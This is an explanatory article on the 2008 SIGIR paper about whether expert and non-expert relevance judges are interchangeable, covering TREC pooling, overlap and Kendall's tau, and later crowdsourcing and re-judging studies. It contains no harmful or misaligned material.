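# "Relevance Assessment: Are Judges Exchangeable and Does It Matter?" (Bailey, Craswell, Soboroff, Thomas, de Vries and Yilmaz, SIGIR 2008)

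## How search systems are scored, and why disagreement between judges seemed harmless

Researchers compare search systems by scoring their results against people's judgments of which documents are relevant. In *Relevance Assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) asked whether it matters who those people are. They compared "gold" judges, who were experts in the task and had posed the search questions, with "silver" judges, who were experts but had not posed the questions, and "bronze" judges, who were not experts and had not posed the questions. The groups often disagreed about individual documents, and the systems' scores and rankings changed slightly but consistently depending on which group's judgments were used. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace the experts, and that gold judges are the best choice.

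Experiments since the late 1960s had suggested that disagreement between judges was harmless. Judges disagreed a great deal about whether individual documents were relevant, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. The way the scores are calculated explains how both can be true.

### From a topic to a ranking of systems

The main setting for such comparisons is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992. Much of TREC relies on test collections. In *Overview of TREC 2007* (2007), the NIST researcher Ellen Voorhees explains that a test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of topics, and relevance judgments, labels that record whether a document is relevant to a topic.

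A topic is a written statement of one information need. It usually has a title, a one-sentence description, and a narrative with the criteria for relevance. One topic from 2007 was for blogs about the performance and trends of mutual funds, and its narrative excluded investment spam and "pure, uninformed conjecture". NIST hires assessors, mostly retired intelligence analysts, to write topics and later judge documents.

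Research groups run their search systems on every topic and submit the ranked results. One system's results for all topics are called a run. Nobody can read the whole collection to find every relevant document, because a million documents at 15 seconds each would take more than 4,100 hours for a single topic. Instead, for each topic, the organisers merge the top documents from many runs, often the first 100 of each, into one list without duplicates, called a pool. The assessor reads the pool while imagining writing a report on the topic, and judges a document relevant if any information in it would go into the report. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

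That last rule could be unfair to a new system that finds relevant documents outside the pool. Justin Zobel tested for this by taking each run in turn, deleting the relevant documents that only that run had found, and scoring it again. Voorhees reports that on the TREC-5 collection, this lowered a run's score by 0.5 percent on average and 3.5 percent at most.

The scores build on precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Average precision also accounts for order. For one topic, it is the mean of the precision values at each relevant document in the list, with a zero for every relevant document the system missed. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system places two of them at ranks 1 and 3 and misses the other. Precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0)/3, or 0.56. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of these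 values over all topics. Where judges use several grades of relevance, researchers often prefer nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which scores each document by its grade, discounts that score more the lower the document is ranked, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ordering.

Researchers want to know how systems rank, which they find by sorting the runs by MAP or nDCG. In her lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees answered critics who thought relevance was too subjective a basis for measurement. She argued that the absolute scores mean little, and that a change of judge matters only if it changes the comparison between systems.

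### Measuring the disagreement

Agreement between judges and agreement between rankings are separate quantities, and they need separate measures. For judges the usual one is overlap. If A is the set of documents that one judge calls relevant and B is the other judge's set, then

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one judge marks 10 documents relevant, another marks 8, and 6 documents are on both lists, the two judges have marked 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 different documents between them, so their overlap is 6/12 = 0.5. Documents that both judges reject are left out because most of a pool is irrelevant, and counting them would make almost any two judges seem to agree closely.

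For rankings the usual measure is Kendall's tau. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of systems. Let P be the number of pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings, and Q the number that are swapped. Then, in the form that *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) gives,

tau = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five systems form 10 pairs. If two rankings agree on the order of nine pairs and swap one, tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Because every pair either keeps its order or is swapped, the share of swapped pairs is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.9 means that one pair in twenty is swapped. Voorhees later proposed 0.9 as the level at which two rankings are effectively equivalent, and many researchers adopted that threshold.

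A high tau can overstate how well two rankings agree, though. A swap between the two best systems counts the same as a swap between the two worst, and including a few very weak systems, which would rank last under any judge, raises tau. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compares human judgments with automatic ones and reports a tau of 0.89 over 75 systems. Without the bottom 15, tau falls to 0.84, which means about 8 percent of pairs are swapped.

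### Judges who disagree, rankings that hold

Disagreement between judges ended the first attempt to compare retrieval systems. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes the test, which C. D. Gull reported in 1956. Two groups with rival indexing methods indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for 98 requests, and judged the results separately. One group found 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998. Each then reconsidered the other's choices, but they still agreed on only 30.9 percent, and the test went no further. According to Saracevic, later experimenters concluded that they should never use more than one judge. Using one judge avoids disagreement but leaves open whether another judge's assessments would have produced a different winner.

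Lesk and Salton (1969) took up that question in *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation*. Eight people posed 48 queries to a collection of 1,268 abstracts in library and information science and judged the abstracts against their own queries. Each then judged abstracts for six queries that someone else had posed. According to Saracevic, the two sets of judgments agreed only 30 percent of the time, but the three search techniques in the test ranked in the same order whichever set was used to score them, and also with the union or intersection of the two. This was a mild test, because three techniques form only three pairs whose order could change.

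Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield II experiments of the 1960s had unexpectedly found that index languages made of single words did better than more elaborate ones. In *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests*, Cleverdon (1970) checked whether the relevance judgments had caused this result. Three experts in aerodynamics, the subject of the collection, each judged the documents for 42 questions afresh, and he recalculated the ranking of 19 index languages. Each of the three new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.921 with the old one.

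These results did not satisfy Harter (1996). In *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, he called the effects of varying judgments "almost completely unstudied". He knew of the earlier experiments but mostly dismissed them because they left out the variables that real users introduce.

Voorhees (1998) answered with a much larger experiment, published in full as *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). She began with TREC-4, which had 49 topics and 33 systems that searched the whole collection. For each topic, two more assessors judged a sample of the pool, made up of up to 200 documents that the topic's author had judged relevant and up to 200 that the author had judged not relevant. According to NIST slides, 14 assessors took part in all. Voorhees dropped one topic because one of the additional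 assessors had found nothing relevant to it.

That left 48 topics with three opinions on each. Choosing one of the three for each topic gives a complete set of judgments, and there are 3^48 such sets, roughly 8 × 10^22. Voorhees drew a sample of them, ranked the systems by MAP under each, and compared the rankings. The two substitutes' overlaps with the topic's author were only 0.42 and 0.49, but the mean tau between rankings was 0.938. By the formula above, this means that about 3 percent of system pairs were ordered differently, or about 16 of the 528 pairs among 33 systems.

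The overlap figures overstate how much the judges agreed. The sample included about 91 percent of the documents that the authors had called relevant but only 14 percent of the rest, so it missed many documents the author had rejected that a substitute might have accepted. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates the overlap across the whole pool at 0.30 and 0.35. The tau of 0.938 may also be somewhat too high, because it reflects only the disagreement within the sample.

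Voorhees's second experiment used TREC-6, with 50 topics and 74 runs. The alternative judgments came from a University of Waterloo team that had judged more than 13,000 documents while preparing its own entry. Overlap was 0.33, and the ranking was again stable.

The pattern also held for search technology developed after the 1990s. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on TREC's 2019 Deep Learning collection, which has short passages, bare queries without narratives, and four grades of relevance. Eight retrieval academics made the new judgments. Overlap fell to 0.15, but the mean tau between system rankings was 0.897.

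### When errors cancel out and when they do not

Averaging over topics explains much of why disagreement between judges seemed harmless. Suppose system X truly leads system Y by 0.03 in average precision, and changing the judge randomly raises or lowers that gap, typically by 0.10 on a single topic. On one topic, Y will score higher nearly four times in ten. Over 50 topics, the random part of the mean gap shrinks to 0.10/√50, about 0.014, and X scores higher about 98 times in 100.

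Older experiments that Saracevic reviews fit this account. In 1992, Robert Burgin scored six ways of representing documents against four sets of judgments on 100 queries. He found no noticeable differences in the averages but many on individual queries. Wallis and Thom's 1996 study used only seven queries, and the same technique did not come first under all three sets of judgments. Disagreement also matters less because judges tend to agree more about the documents that systems rank near the top, which carry most of the weight in MAP.

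Averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour one system. If a judge's mistakes favour Y by 0.04 on every topic, the mean gap also shifts by 0.04, and Y wins whether there are 50 topics or 5,000. For example, a judge who does not know the subject might accept any document containing the query words. On topic after topic, this would favour systems that match words over systems that find the right answer in different wording.

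Ian Soboroff, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, ran into an error of this kind when he took Voorhees's result to its extreme. He recalls in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that the result surprised him, and that he wondered what would happen if he picked the "relevant" documents from the pools at random. The resulting ranking correlated moderately well with the official one, but the best systems landed in the middle or near the bottom. His random choice favoured documents that many systems had retrieved, so a system got no credit for finding good documents that the others had missed.

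Saracevic hypothesizes from the literature that people with less expertise agree less and also accept more documents. Accepting too many documents does far more damage than rejecting too many. In the TREC-4 pools, the topic authors judged 8.2 percent of documents relevant. A judge who wrongly rejects one in twenty of those loses relevant documents equal to 0.4 percent of the pool. Wrongly accepting one in twenty of the others adds 4.6 percent, which is more than half the number of relevant documents. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff (2010) simulated both kinds of judge and found that lenient judges disrupted the ranking of systems, while strict ones left it stable.

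A high overall tau can also hide a shift that affects one type of system. In the repetition by Parry and colleagues, search models built on large language models, or trained on their output, changed rank the most under the new judgments and often dropped.

Voorhees's experiments were unlikely to reveal such leanings, because nobody in them had to judge a specialist's question without knowing the specialist's work. On TREC-4, both substitute judges were NIST assessors, like the topic's author. They differed from the author mainly in not having written the topic, so they most resemble the silver judges of 2008. The Waterloo team came from outside NIST, but its members were experienced searchers, and the documents were largely news that an educated adult can follow.

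## The 2008 experiment with gold, silver and bronze judges

The Enterprise track of TREC 2007 made it possible to test how well outsiders judge relevance for specialists' questions. A track is a part of TREC with its own task, and this one dealt with search inside organisations. The documents came from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO staff wrote the topics, but the research groups whose systems were competing judged which documents were relevant.

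### A search task from a real job

In *The CSIRO enterprise search test collection*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2007) explain that they tied the collection to real work at CSIRO to make it a more valid model of enterprise search. The documents were all 370,715 of CSIRO's public web pages as of March 2007. The intended users were CSIRO's science communicators, who promote the agency's work and deal with industry, government, the media and the public. Their job includes reading and writing these pages.

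*Overview of the TREC 2007 Enterprise Track* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2007) describes the task, in which a communicator has to build an overview page on a subject that lacks one and needs to find the "key pages" to list on it. Judges graded a page 2 if it was highly likely to be a key page, 1 if it was possibly a key page or at least informative for someone building the overview, and 0 if it was not a key page.

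This is a stricter test than the usual TREC one, which counts a document as relevant if it contains a single useful piece of information. The guidelines allowed judges to give a 0 to pages that were on topic but out of date, unimportant, too informal or written for too narrow an audience. Judges therefore had to understand the subject and have some sense of which CSIRO pages mattered.

The organisers emailed all the science communicators to ask for topics in their own areas. Nine communicators supplied 25 usable topics. The usual number is 50, so the organisers went back to one of the nine, who wrote another 25. Each topic had a short query, a narrative, about four examples of key pages and a short list of key contacts at CSIRO.

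The contacts were for a second task, in which systems had to name the right people to ask about a subject. The organisers took the correct answers for this task directly from the topic authors. On three topics written by one science communicator, the systems named five science communicators as experts. The topic authors would never have nominated themselves, because their job is to publicise the research. An outsider who lacked this inside knowledge and worked only from the web pages could easily make the same mistake as the systems.

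### Who judged the pages

The groups submitted 63 runs for the document task. Of these, 43 were automatic, 15 also used the example pages, and 5 involved human help. For each topic, the pool contained the top 75 pages from two runs per group. With 16 groups, a pool could contain up to 2,400 pages before the organisers removed duplicates. Participants then judged the pools using software hosted by CSIRO. Under the guidelines, they were to read the query and narrative, and could search the web to learn about the subject.

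After the TREC workshop, the organisers asked CSIRO staff to judge some of the same pages again. The gold judges were the science communicators who had written the topics. The silver judges were other science communicators, who knew the task but had not written the topics, and the bronze judges were the track participants.

Silver judges were experts in the task but not necessarily in the subject. The communicators came from several CSIRO divisions, so a silver judge might know what belongs on an overview page but little about the science it covers.

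Differences between gold and silver judges mainly show the effect of having written the topic, and differences between silver and bronze judges mainly show the effect of task expertise. The experiment had no group of people who posed their own question but were not experts in the task, although many web search users are in that position.

Bronze judges covered all 50 topics, while the gold and silver judges covered only samples of pages for 33 topics. *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) suggests that cost may have been the reason. *Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2017) counts 3,004 re-judged topic-page pairs, or about 91 pages per topic.

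The ordinary formulas count every unjudged page as not relevant, so with such a sample a system would lose credit for relevant pages that nobody judged. Researchers instead estimate the score by letting each sampled page represent similar pages outside the sample.

The next year's Enterprise track used a method of this kind, described in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* (Balog, Thomas and colleagues, 2008). Judges saw every page that a system had placed in the top three, one in five from ranks 4 to 25, and one in ten from ranks 26 to 75. Suppose they find two relevant pages in the first group, one in the second and one in the third. The page from the second group counts as five and the one from the third as ten, so the estimate is 2 + 5 + 10 = 17 relevant pages, although the judges found only four. Inferred average precision, the track's main measure, applies the same idea to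 average precision. Such estimates are noisy. In this example, one more relevant page in the third group would raise the estimate from 17 to 27.

### Low agreement, small but consistent differences

The abstract by Bailey and colleagues reports low agreement between the classes of judges and small but consistent differences in scores and rankings, but it gives no numbers for these findings. The track overview also gives no overlap figures or values of tau.

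Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2012), in *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, describe the 2008 paper as showing that judgments from non-experts could still separate good systems from bad ones but were less useful for telling the top systems apart.

The 2008 paper attributes the problem with bronze judges to "unfamiliarity with task and topic context" (quoted in Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*). An invented example shows how this could change a ranking. A communicator is building an overview page on soil salinity. System X returns three key pages and two off-topic pages. System Y returns one key page and four minor pages about salinity, such as an old press release and a staff seminar notice.

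An outsider who accepts any page about salinity gives X a precision at 5 (the share of the first five results that are relevant) of 0.6 and gives Y 1.0. The communicator accepts only key pages, so X still scores 0.6 but Y scores 0.2. The two judges therefore rank X and Y in opposite orders. If Y tends to return minor pages on every topic, averaging over topics will not remove the outsider's error.

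The real bronze judges differed from the experts in a more complicated way. Goldberg and colleagues looked at the re-judged pages from the two runs with the highest precision at 20, which came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and York University. They treated the new CSIRO judgments as gold and counted how often the bronze judges had agreed with them.

| | CAS run | York run |
|---|---|---|
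| Pages the gold judges called relevant | 38 | 50 |
| Of these, pages the bronze judges also accepted | 17 | 14 |
| Pages the gold judges called not relevant | 262 | 285 |
| Of these, pages the bronze judges accepted | 46 | 55 |

On the CAS pages, the bronze judges accepted 63 pages and the gold judges accepted 38, but only 17 pages were on both lists, an overlap of 17/84, or 0.20. For the York pages, the overlap was 14/105, or 0.13. The bronze judges were more lenient overall, like the outsider in the example, but they also rejected more than half of the pages that the gold judges accepted, so making them stricter would not have been enough to fix the disagreement.

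Goldberg and colleagues calculated that it would take 569,154 topics to show that one of these two runs was really better. The exact number is unreliable because the calculation assumes that bronze judges are equally accurate on all pages. In the York sample, bronze judges accepted 28 percent of the pages that gold judges called relevant and 19 percent of the rest. If those rates held everywhere, they would accept between 19 and 28 percent of any list, but in the official results they accepted 51 percent of York's top 20 pages. Either the re-judged pages were unlike the top 20, or the bronze judges behaved differently on highly ranked pages.

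### Two abstracts, two conclusions

The paper's abstract has two versions, the published one and one in NIST's online publication record. Both define the classes identically and report the same low agreement and "consistent but small differences", but their conclusions differ.

| | Published abstract | NIST's record |
|---|---|---|
| Test collections | "not completely robust to changes of judge" | "somewhat robust to changes of judge" |
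| Bronze judges | "may not be able to substitute for topic and task experts" | "may be able to substitute for topic and task experts" |
| Relative performance of systems | its changes are the reason bronze judges may not substitute | calls for "some caution" |
| Gold judges | preferred | preferred |

The NIST text is probably an earlier draft. It contains stray hyphens in the middle of words, as if copied from a typeset manuscript with narrow columns. Its record also lists Alan Smeaton as an author where the bibliographic entry for Bailey and colleagues lists Arjen de Vries. The track overview, which cites the paper as forthcoming, already gives the more negative conclusion. None of this proves which text came first, but the published version is the one to cite for the paper's conclusion.

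Both conclusions are reasonable, because the importance of a small difference depends on which systems someone wants to compare. In the official 2007 results, which used bronze judgments, the MAP scores of each group's best automatic run ranged from 0.028 to 0.422 across the 16 groups. A small change in the scores could not move the last run to the top, but it could swap the first two, which scored 0.422 and 0.416. Nine of the 15 gaps between neighbouring runs were smaller than 0.01.

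If a new set of judges changed the gaps between runs by just 0.01, that would be enough to swap first with second, third with fourth, and so on down to eleventh with twelfth. Six of the 120 pairs formed by the 16 runs would change order, so tau would be (114 − 6)/120 = 0.90. By the usual threshold, the two rankings would be effectively equivalent. Someone who wanted to weed out poor systems could accept the bronze judgments, as the NIST version allows, but anyone looking for the best system would get a different answer and have good reason to prefer the published version.

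According to the track overview, a different run from the University of Waterloo would have come second if the organisers had sorted by nDCG, which gives more credit for highly relevant pages. That run expanded the query with words from pages it had already found. Query expansion seemed to help more with finding highly relevant pages than with finding relevant pages in general. A judge who cannot tell a key page from an ordinary page on the same subject could therefore undervalue systems that use it.

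### Was it the class or the individual?

The experiment used one organisation, one kind of job and 33 topics. CSIRO's communicators had an unusually specific goal, and outsiders may be at less of a disadvantage when the question is about general news or any useful page will do. Thirty-three topics are also few for distinguishing systems whose scores differ by less than 0.01, especially when those scores are estimated from samples.

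The bronze judges were also unusual outsiders, because they were search researchers who knew how relevance judging works and had a professional interest in the collection. People with less experience or motivation might do worse.

The bronze judges also had a stake in the results, because the pools included pages from their own systems. If the 16 groups had divided the 50 topics equally, each would have judged about three. A group that raised its own average precision by 0.10 on three topics would have gained 0.006 in MAP, which is the gap between the first two runs. There is no evidence that anyone did this, even unconsciously, but this stake means that the bronze and gold judges differed in more than expertise.

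The hardest problem is separating the effect of a judge's class from the effect of the individual. Any two people will disagree about some pages, even if they have the same job. To show that class matters, a study has to find that judges from different classes disagree more, or in a more consistent direction, than judges from the same class.

The 2007 topics make it difficult to separate the effect of being a gold judge from differences between individual judges. Each topic has only one author, so a study can't compare two gold judges on the same topic. It can only average over many authors, and this collection had nine. One of them wrote 25 topics in the second round and at least one in the first, so at least 26 of the 50 topics came from the same person. The other eight wrote at most 24 between them, so at least nine of the 33 re-judged topics were by that one author. If that author was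 unusually strict about key pages, the gold scores would differ from the others in a consistent direction, and the difference would look like an effect of judge class.

The 2008 track gives a rough idea of how much rankings change when all the judges are bronze. It used the same web pages but new topics, taken from emails the public had sent to CSIRO's enquiries staff. Participants again made the judgments, and the organisers assigned each topic to up to three groups. Balog and colleagues ranked 56 runs using the first group's judgments and again using the second's, and found a tau of 0.92 between the two rankings. They also made 50 sets of judgments by choosing one group at random for each topic. The mean tau between the resulting rankings was 0.95, and the lowest was 0.89.

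Switching from bronze to gold judges would have to change the ranking by more than this to show a clear effect of judge class on the overall order. Even this comparison probably makes bronze judges look more interchangeable than they are. For 24 of the 67 completed topics, only one group made judgments, so every set used the same judgments for those topics. The bronze judges of 2008 also had more help than those of 2007.

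The organisers had concluded from the earlier experiment that participants needed additional resources to make judgments comparable to those of CSIRO insiders. For each topic, they therefore showed the judges the reply that the enquiries staff had sent, with links to any CSIRO pages it mentioned. This approach assumes that outsiders misjudge pages partly because they lack information that someone could give them. The organisers could not test that assumption in the 2008 track because no CSIRO staff were available to judge the pages for comparison.

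## Later studies that replaced expert judges with other people

Crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone can do small tasks for a few cents each, soon provided much cheaper bronze judges than the search researchers of 2007. If these workers could replace experts, test collections would cost far less to build.

### Crowd workers in place of experts

In 2009, Omar Alonso and Stefano Mizzaro published a workshop paper called "Can we get rid of TREC assessors?" According to Clough and colleagues, the paper showed that Mechanical Turk workers could provide reliable judgments, although the task needed careful design. In a fuller 2012 study, Alonso and Mizzaro had workers re-judge 206 topic-document pairs from TREC-7 and TREC-8, and argued that the combined judgments of several workers were a good substitute for TREC's own. Sakai and colleagues point out that Alonso and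 Mizzaro did not discuss the effect on system rankings.

Clough and colleagues did look at rankings. They modelled their experiment on the 2008 paper but used a specialist collection, the website of the UK National Archives. They took 48 popular queries from the search logs, added a short description of what the searcher wanted, and collected the top ten results from two search engines, A and B. An expert who had run the Archives' search for about three years judged the results, and so did 73 Mechanical Turk workers.

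Both the expert and the workers ranked engine A above engine B. The expert's judgments gave A a precision at 10 of 0.81 and B 0.51, while the workers' gave 0.77 and 0.63. The gap fell from 0.30 to 0.14 with the workers' judgments, mainly because they were too generous to B. The workers also said they were about equally satisfied with both engines, whereas the expert clearly preferred A.

A gap of 0.14 takes about 4.6 times as many queries to detect as a gap of 0.30, if scores still vary as much from query to query. The workers cost $43 in all and the expert $106, so having workers judge 4.6 times as many queries would have cost nearly $200. Hiring fewer than ten workers per result list would have been cheaper but noisier.

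On informational queries, where people want to learn about a subject rather than find a particular page, the workers' scores had no correlation with the expert's for A and a correlation of 0.52 for B. Clough and colleagues concluded that crowd workers may not be able to compare two good engines. The lack of correlation for A may be partly because it did well on most queries, which left little variation for the workers to match. The study also had only one expert, so some of the difference may reflect that person's taste.

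### NIST, professional and crowd judges

*On Judgments Obtained from a Commercial Search Engine* (Yilmaz, Kazai and colleagues, 2012) compared three groups of judges on the same web pages. Two of its four authors, Emine Yilmaz and Nick Craswell, had also worked on the 2008 paper. The 2012 paper cites the 2008 paper as evidence that a different population of judges can change the outcome of an evaluation, and contrasts it with Voorhees's finding that judges from the same population give fairly stable results.

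The topics came from TREC's Web tracks of 2009 and 2010, with 50 in each year. The authors collected 1,603 pages from the top ten Google and Bing results for these topics. Trained judges employed by a search engine company rated the pages, as did untrained workers from the crowdsourcing site Clickworker. The authors then ranked the systems submitted to TREC by nDCG, using only pages that NIST's assessors had also judged. These are the values of Kendall's tau between the rankings:

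| Judges compared | TREC 2009 runs | TREC 2010 runs |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and professional | 0.897 | 0.639 |
| NIST and crowd | 0.861 | 0.538 |
| Professional and crowd | 0.928 | 0.784 |

The share of system pairs that NIST and crowd judgments ranked in opposite orders rose from 7 percent in 2009 to 23 percent in 2010. Yilmaz and colleagues give two reasons. The 2010 systems performed very similarly, so small changes in the scores could reorder them. The NIST judges also had descriptions that narrowed each query to particular meanings, while the two other groups of judges saw only the query. Both of those groups gave the top rating to many pages that the NIST judges rated not relevant.

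The missing descriptions can't explain the whole drop, because the professional and crowd judges lacked them in 2009 too. These two groups also agreed less with each other in 2010, which fits the explanation that the systems were close. In both years, though, the professionals' rankings of the systems were closer to those of the untrained crowd workers than to NIST's. Having the same information and rating scale seems to have mattered more than training.

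### What descriptions and voting can fix

Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, gave outsiders much more information. Twenty people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, supplied search tasks from their own lives and explained the background and what would count as relevant. For 16 of these tasks, the person who supplied the task and five other participants each judged 15 web pages.

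In the study by Wakeling and colleagues, outsiders agreed with the topic's owner 79 percent of the time, and overlap was 0.61, higher than in Voorhees's experiments. The study did not test system rankings. Wakeling and colleagues cite the 2008 paper as evidence that topic knowledge improves judgments, but in their data, outsiders who knew more about a topic did not agree more with its owner. Most outsiders rated their knowledge very low, though, so the study had little chance of detecting such an effect.

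Taking a majority vote of the five outsiders did not help, because the majority also matched the owner on 79 percent of pages. If each outsider had been right 79 percent of the time and their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 93 percent of the time. Instead, they tended to be wrong on the same pages, and voting cannot correct a misunderstanding that most of the judges share.

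*Mix and Match* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) tested voting on a larger scale, with crowd judgments for two TREC collections. The workers' majority vote agreed with NIST on 65 percent of documents in a 2009 collection with 100 topics, and on 80 percent in a 2014 collection with 50 topics. Giving more weight to workers who seemed reliable raised these figures to 70 and 81 percent. The crowd was again too lenient, especially in 2009, when the majority accepted more than half of the documents NIST had rejected.

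Kutlu and colleagues then replaced some of the crowd judgments with NIST's to see how many they needed for the resulting system ranking to reach a tau of 0.9 with the all-NIST ranking. The best method used NIST judgments for the topics on which the crowd disagreed with NIST most, which organisers would not know in advance. It needed NIST judgments for 55 percent of the 2009 documents but only 15 to 20 percent of the 2014 ones. A more practical method used NIST judgments for the documents that systems ranked highest. This consistently worked better than random selection for the 2014 collection, but not for the 2009 one.

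### Correcting bronze judgments with a gold sample

Goldberg and colleagues took a different approach in 2017. They let bronze judges do most of the work, had a gold judge check a sample, and used the result to correct the systems' scores. The method has four steps:

1. Bronze judges label all the results. Let j be the share they call relevant.
2. A gold judge re-judges a random sample. Let r be the share of truly relevant results that the bronze judges accepted, and s the share of irrelevant results that they rejected.
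3. Let g be the unknown share of all results that the gold judge would accept. The bronze judges accept a share r of the relevant results and a share 1 − s of the rest, so j = g × r + (1 − g) × (1 − s). Solving for g gives the corrected precision:

g = (j − 1 + s) / (r + s − 1)

4. Calculate the uncertainty of g from the uncertainty in j, r and s, and use it to test whether two systems really differ.

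In a simulation with a true precision of 0.4, r of 0.9 and s of 0.8, the uncorrected 95 percent confidence interval contained the true precision only 5 percent of the time, while the corrected interval contained it 95 percent of the time.

Goldberg and colleagues also applied the method at eBay, where Goldberg worked. Bronze judges rated the top three results for thousands of queries in two rounds about ten days apart. Precision rose from 0.626 to 0.639, an apparently significant change (p = 0.011). An in-house expert then checked 143 judgments, which gave an r of 0.729 and an s of 0.798. The corrected precisions were 0.805 and 0.828, but they were so uncertain that the p-value rose to 0.841. The researchers concluded that the improvement was an illusion.

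That conclusion depends on the questionable assumption that errors in estimating r and s were independent between the two rounds. Nearly all the added uncertainty came from this assumption, but both rounds used the same r and s. If the judges' error rates really were the same in both rounds, an error in estimating them would move both corrected scores together and could not create or hide a difference between them. Independence would make sense if the two rounds had different judges with different error rates, which was possible, but then each round needed its own gold sample.

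The method also fails on the 2007 TREC data, where the error rates from the re-judged pages did not fit the top 20 results. For the CAS and York runs, the formula gives corrected precisions of 1.30 and 3.68, but precision cannot exceed 1. In their longer 2018 paper, Goldberg and colleagues called the data "simply not consistent". With both scores capped at 1, the runs tie, and adding more topics could not separate them.

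The method also assumes that bronze judges are wrong whenever they disagree with gold judges. This is reasonable at eBay, where the company decides what counts as relevant. Under its guidelines, for example, basketball shoes are not relevant to the query "basketball". Without such rules, a second gold judge might agree with the bronze judges.

### Gold judges make mistakes too

Sakai and colleagues tested how reliable gold judges are by serving as gold judges themselves. They built a web search collection for NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, and the seven authors wrote 50 topics about things they wanted to know. For each of 10,333 topic-document pairs, they collected one gold judgment and two bronze ones. One bronze judgment came from a group of five students at Waseda University, and the other from a group of five professional labellers from a Chinese company.

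The professionals spent 41 seconds on each document, the topic authors 26 and the students 21. On the 25 topics where all three groups saw the documents in the same order, the nDCG ranking of the 18 runs based on the professionals' judgments had a tau of 0.739 with the gold ranking. The ranking based on the students' judgments had a tau of 0.490. Sakai and colleagues concluded that bronze judges' motivation or experience may matter more than whether a judge is gold or bronze.

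These values are imprecise because there were few runs and topics. Two rankings of the runs, each based on the professionals' judgments for a separate half of the topics, had a tau of just 0.686. Changing the topics therefore altered the ranking about as much as replacing the gold judges with professionals.

The order of the documents also affected agreement. The bronze judges always started with the documents that many systems had ranked highly. For half the topics, the gold judges did too, and 24 percent of the documents that the gold judge accepted were rejected by at least one bronze judge. For the other topics, the gold judges saw the documents in random order, and the figure was 39 percent. Some agreement between judges may therefore come from a shared tendency to accept documents that appear early in the list.

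The bronze judges seemed more lenient than the gold judges, so the authors re-examined documents that the gold judges had rejected but both bronze groups had accepted. They decided that almost half were relevant. They knew which documents the bronze judges had accepted, and this may have swayed them. Still, some of the apparent leniency is probably due to gold judges missing relevant documents. The eBay method also has this problem, because it would count each such miss as a bronze error.

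### People scored as if they were search systems

In Parry and colleagues' re-annotation of the TREC 2019 Deep Learning collection, eight academics re-judged documents for the 43 topics, with two academics assigned to each topic. Each academic judged about 1,125 topic-document pairs. They saw every document originally judged at least somewhat relevant and a sample of the others, but not the original grades.

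Much of the disagreement came from the four-grade scale. Reducing the grades to relevant or not relevant raised overlap with the original judgments from about 0.15 to between 0.45 and 0.48. Judges also disagreed because they had only the query from which to guess who was searching. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one judge imagined a patient's sibling, while another imagined a medical searcher who already knew the terms, and so rejected nearly everything.

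When all the judgments came from the new judges, the system rankings still had a mean tau of 0.879 with the original ranking, so about 6 percent of system pairs swapped places. Among the systems based on large language models, those that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results fell significantly, while those that used RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often rose.

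Parry and colleagues then scored the new judges as if they were a search system. For each topic, they averaged the judges' grades, ranked the documents by that average, and scored the ranking against the original judgments. It reached an nDCG@10 (nDCG over the first ten results) of 0.81, with a margin of about 0.05. The best search systems score between 0.78 and 0.80, within that margin, so researchers can no longer use this test to distinguish them from people.

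To get a perfect score of 1, a system would have to reproduce the original judges' grades, which other careful people do not do. Parry and colleagues therefore treat 0.81 as a practical ceiling. They suggest that a system scoring higher may have learned the original judges' preferences rather than become better at search. This could happen unintentionally, because researchers have reused the collection for years and often train new models on the output of earlier models that did well on it.

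The ceiling applies to this collection and this group of judges. People might agree more and score higher with detailed topic descriptions. The ceiling also applies only to the top of the list. Among the judged documents, the human ranking placed 86 percent of the relevant ones in its first 100, compared with 65 to 69 percent for the systems.

### Why some rankings held and others did not

Later evidence only partly supports the idea that specialist subjects are the most likely to produce unstable rankings. The 2008 paper might suggest this, because it attributed the problem with bronze judges to unfamiliarity with the task and topic. In the specialist archive, however, the crowd picked the right engine, and the largest changes in rankings came from general web topics. Wakeling and colleagues also mention a study of legal searches in which people without legal expertise judged better than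 experts. Outsiders often don't know what the searcher wants, and that can happen with any subject.

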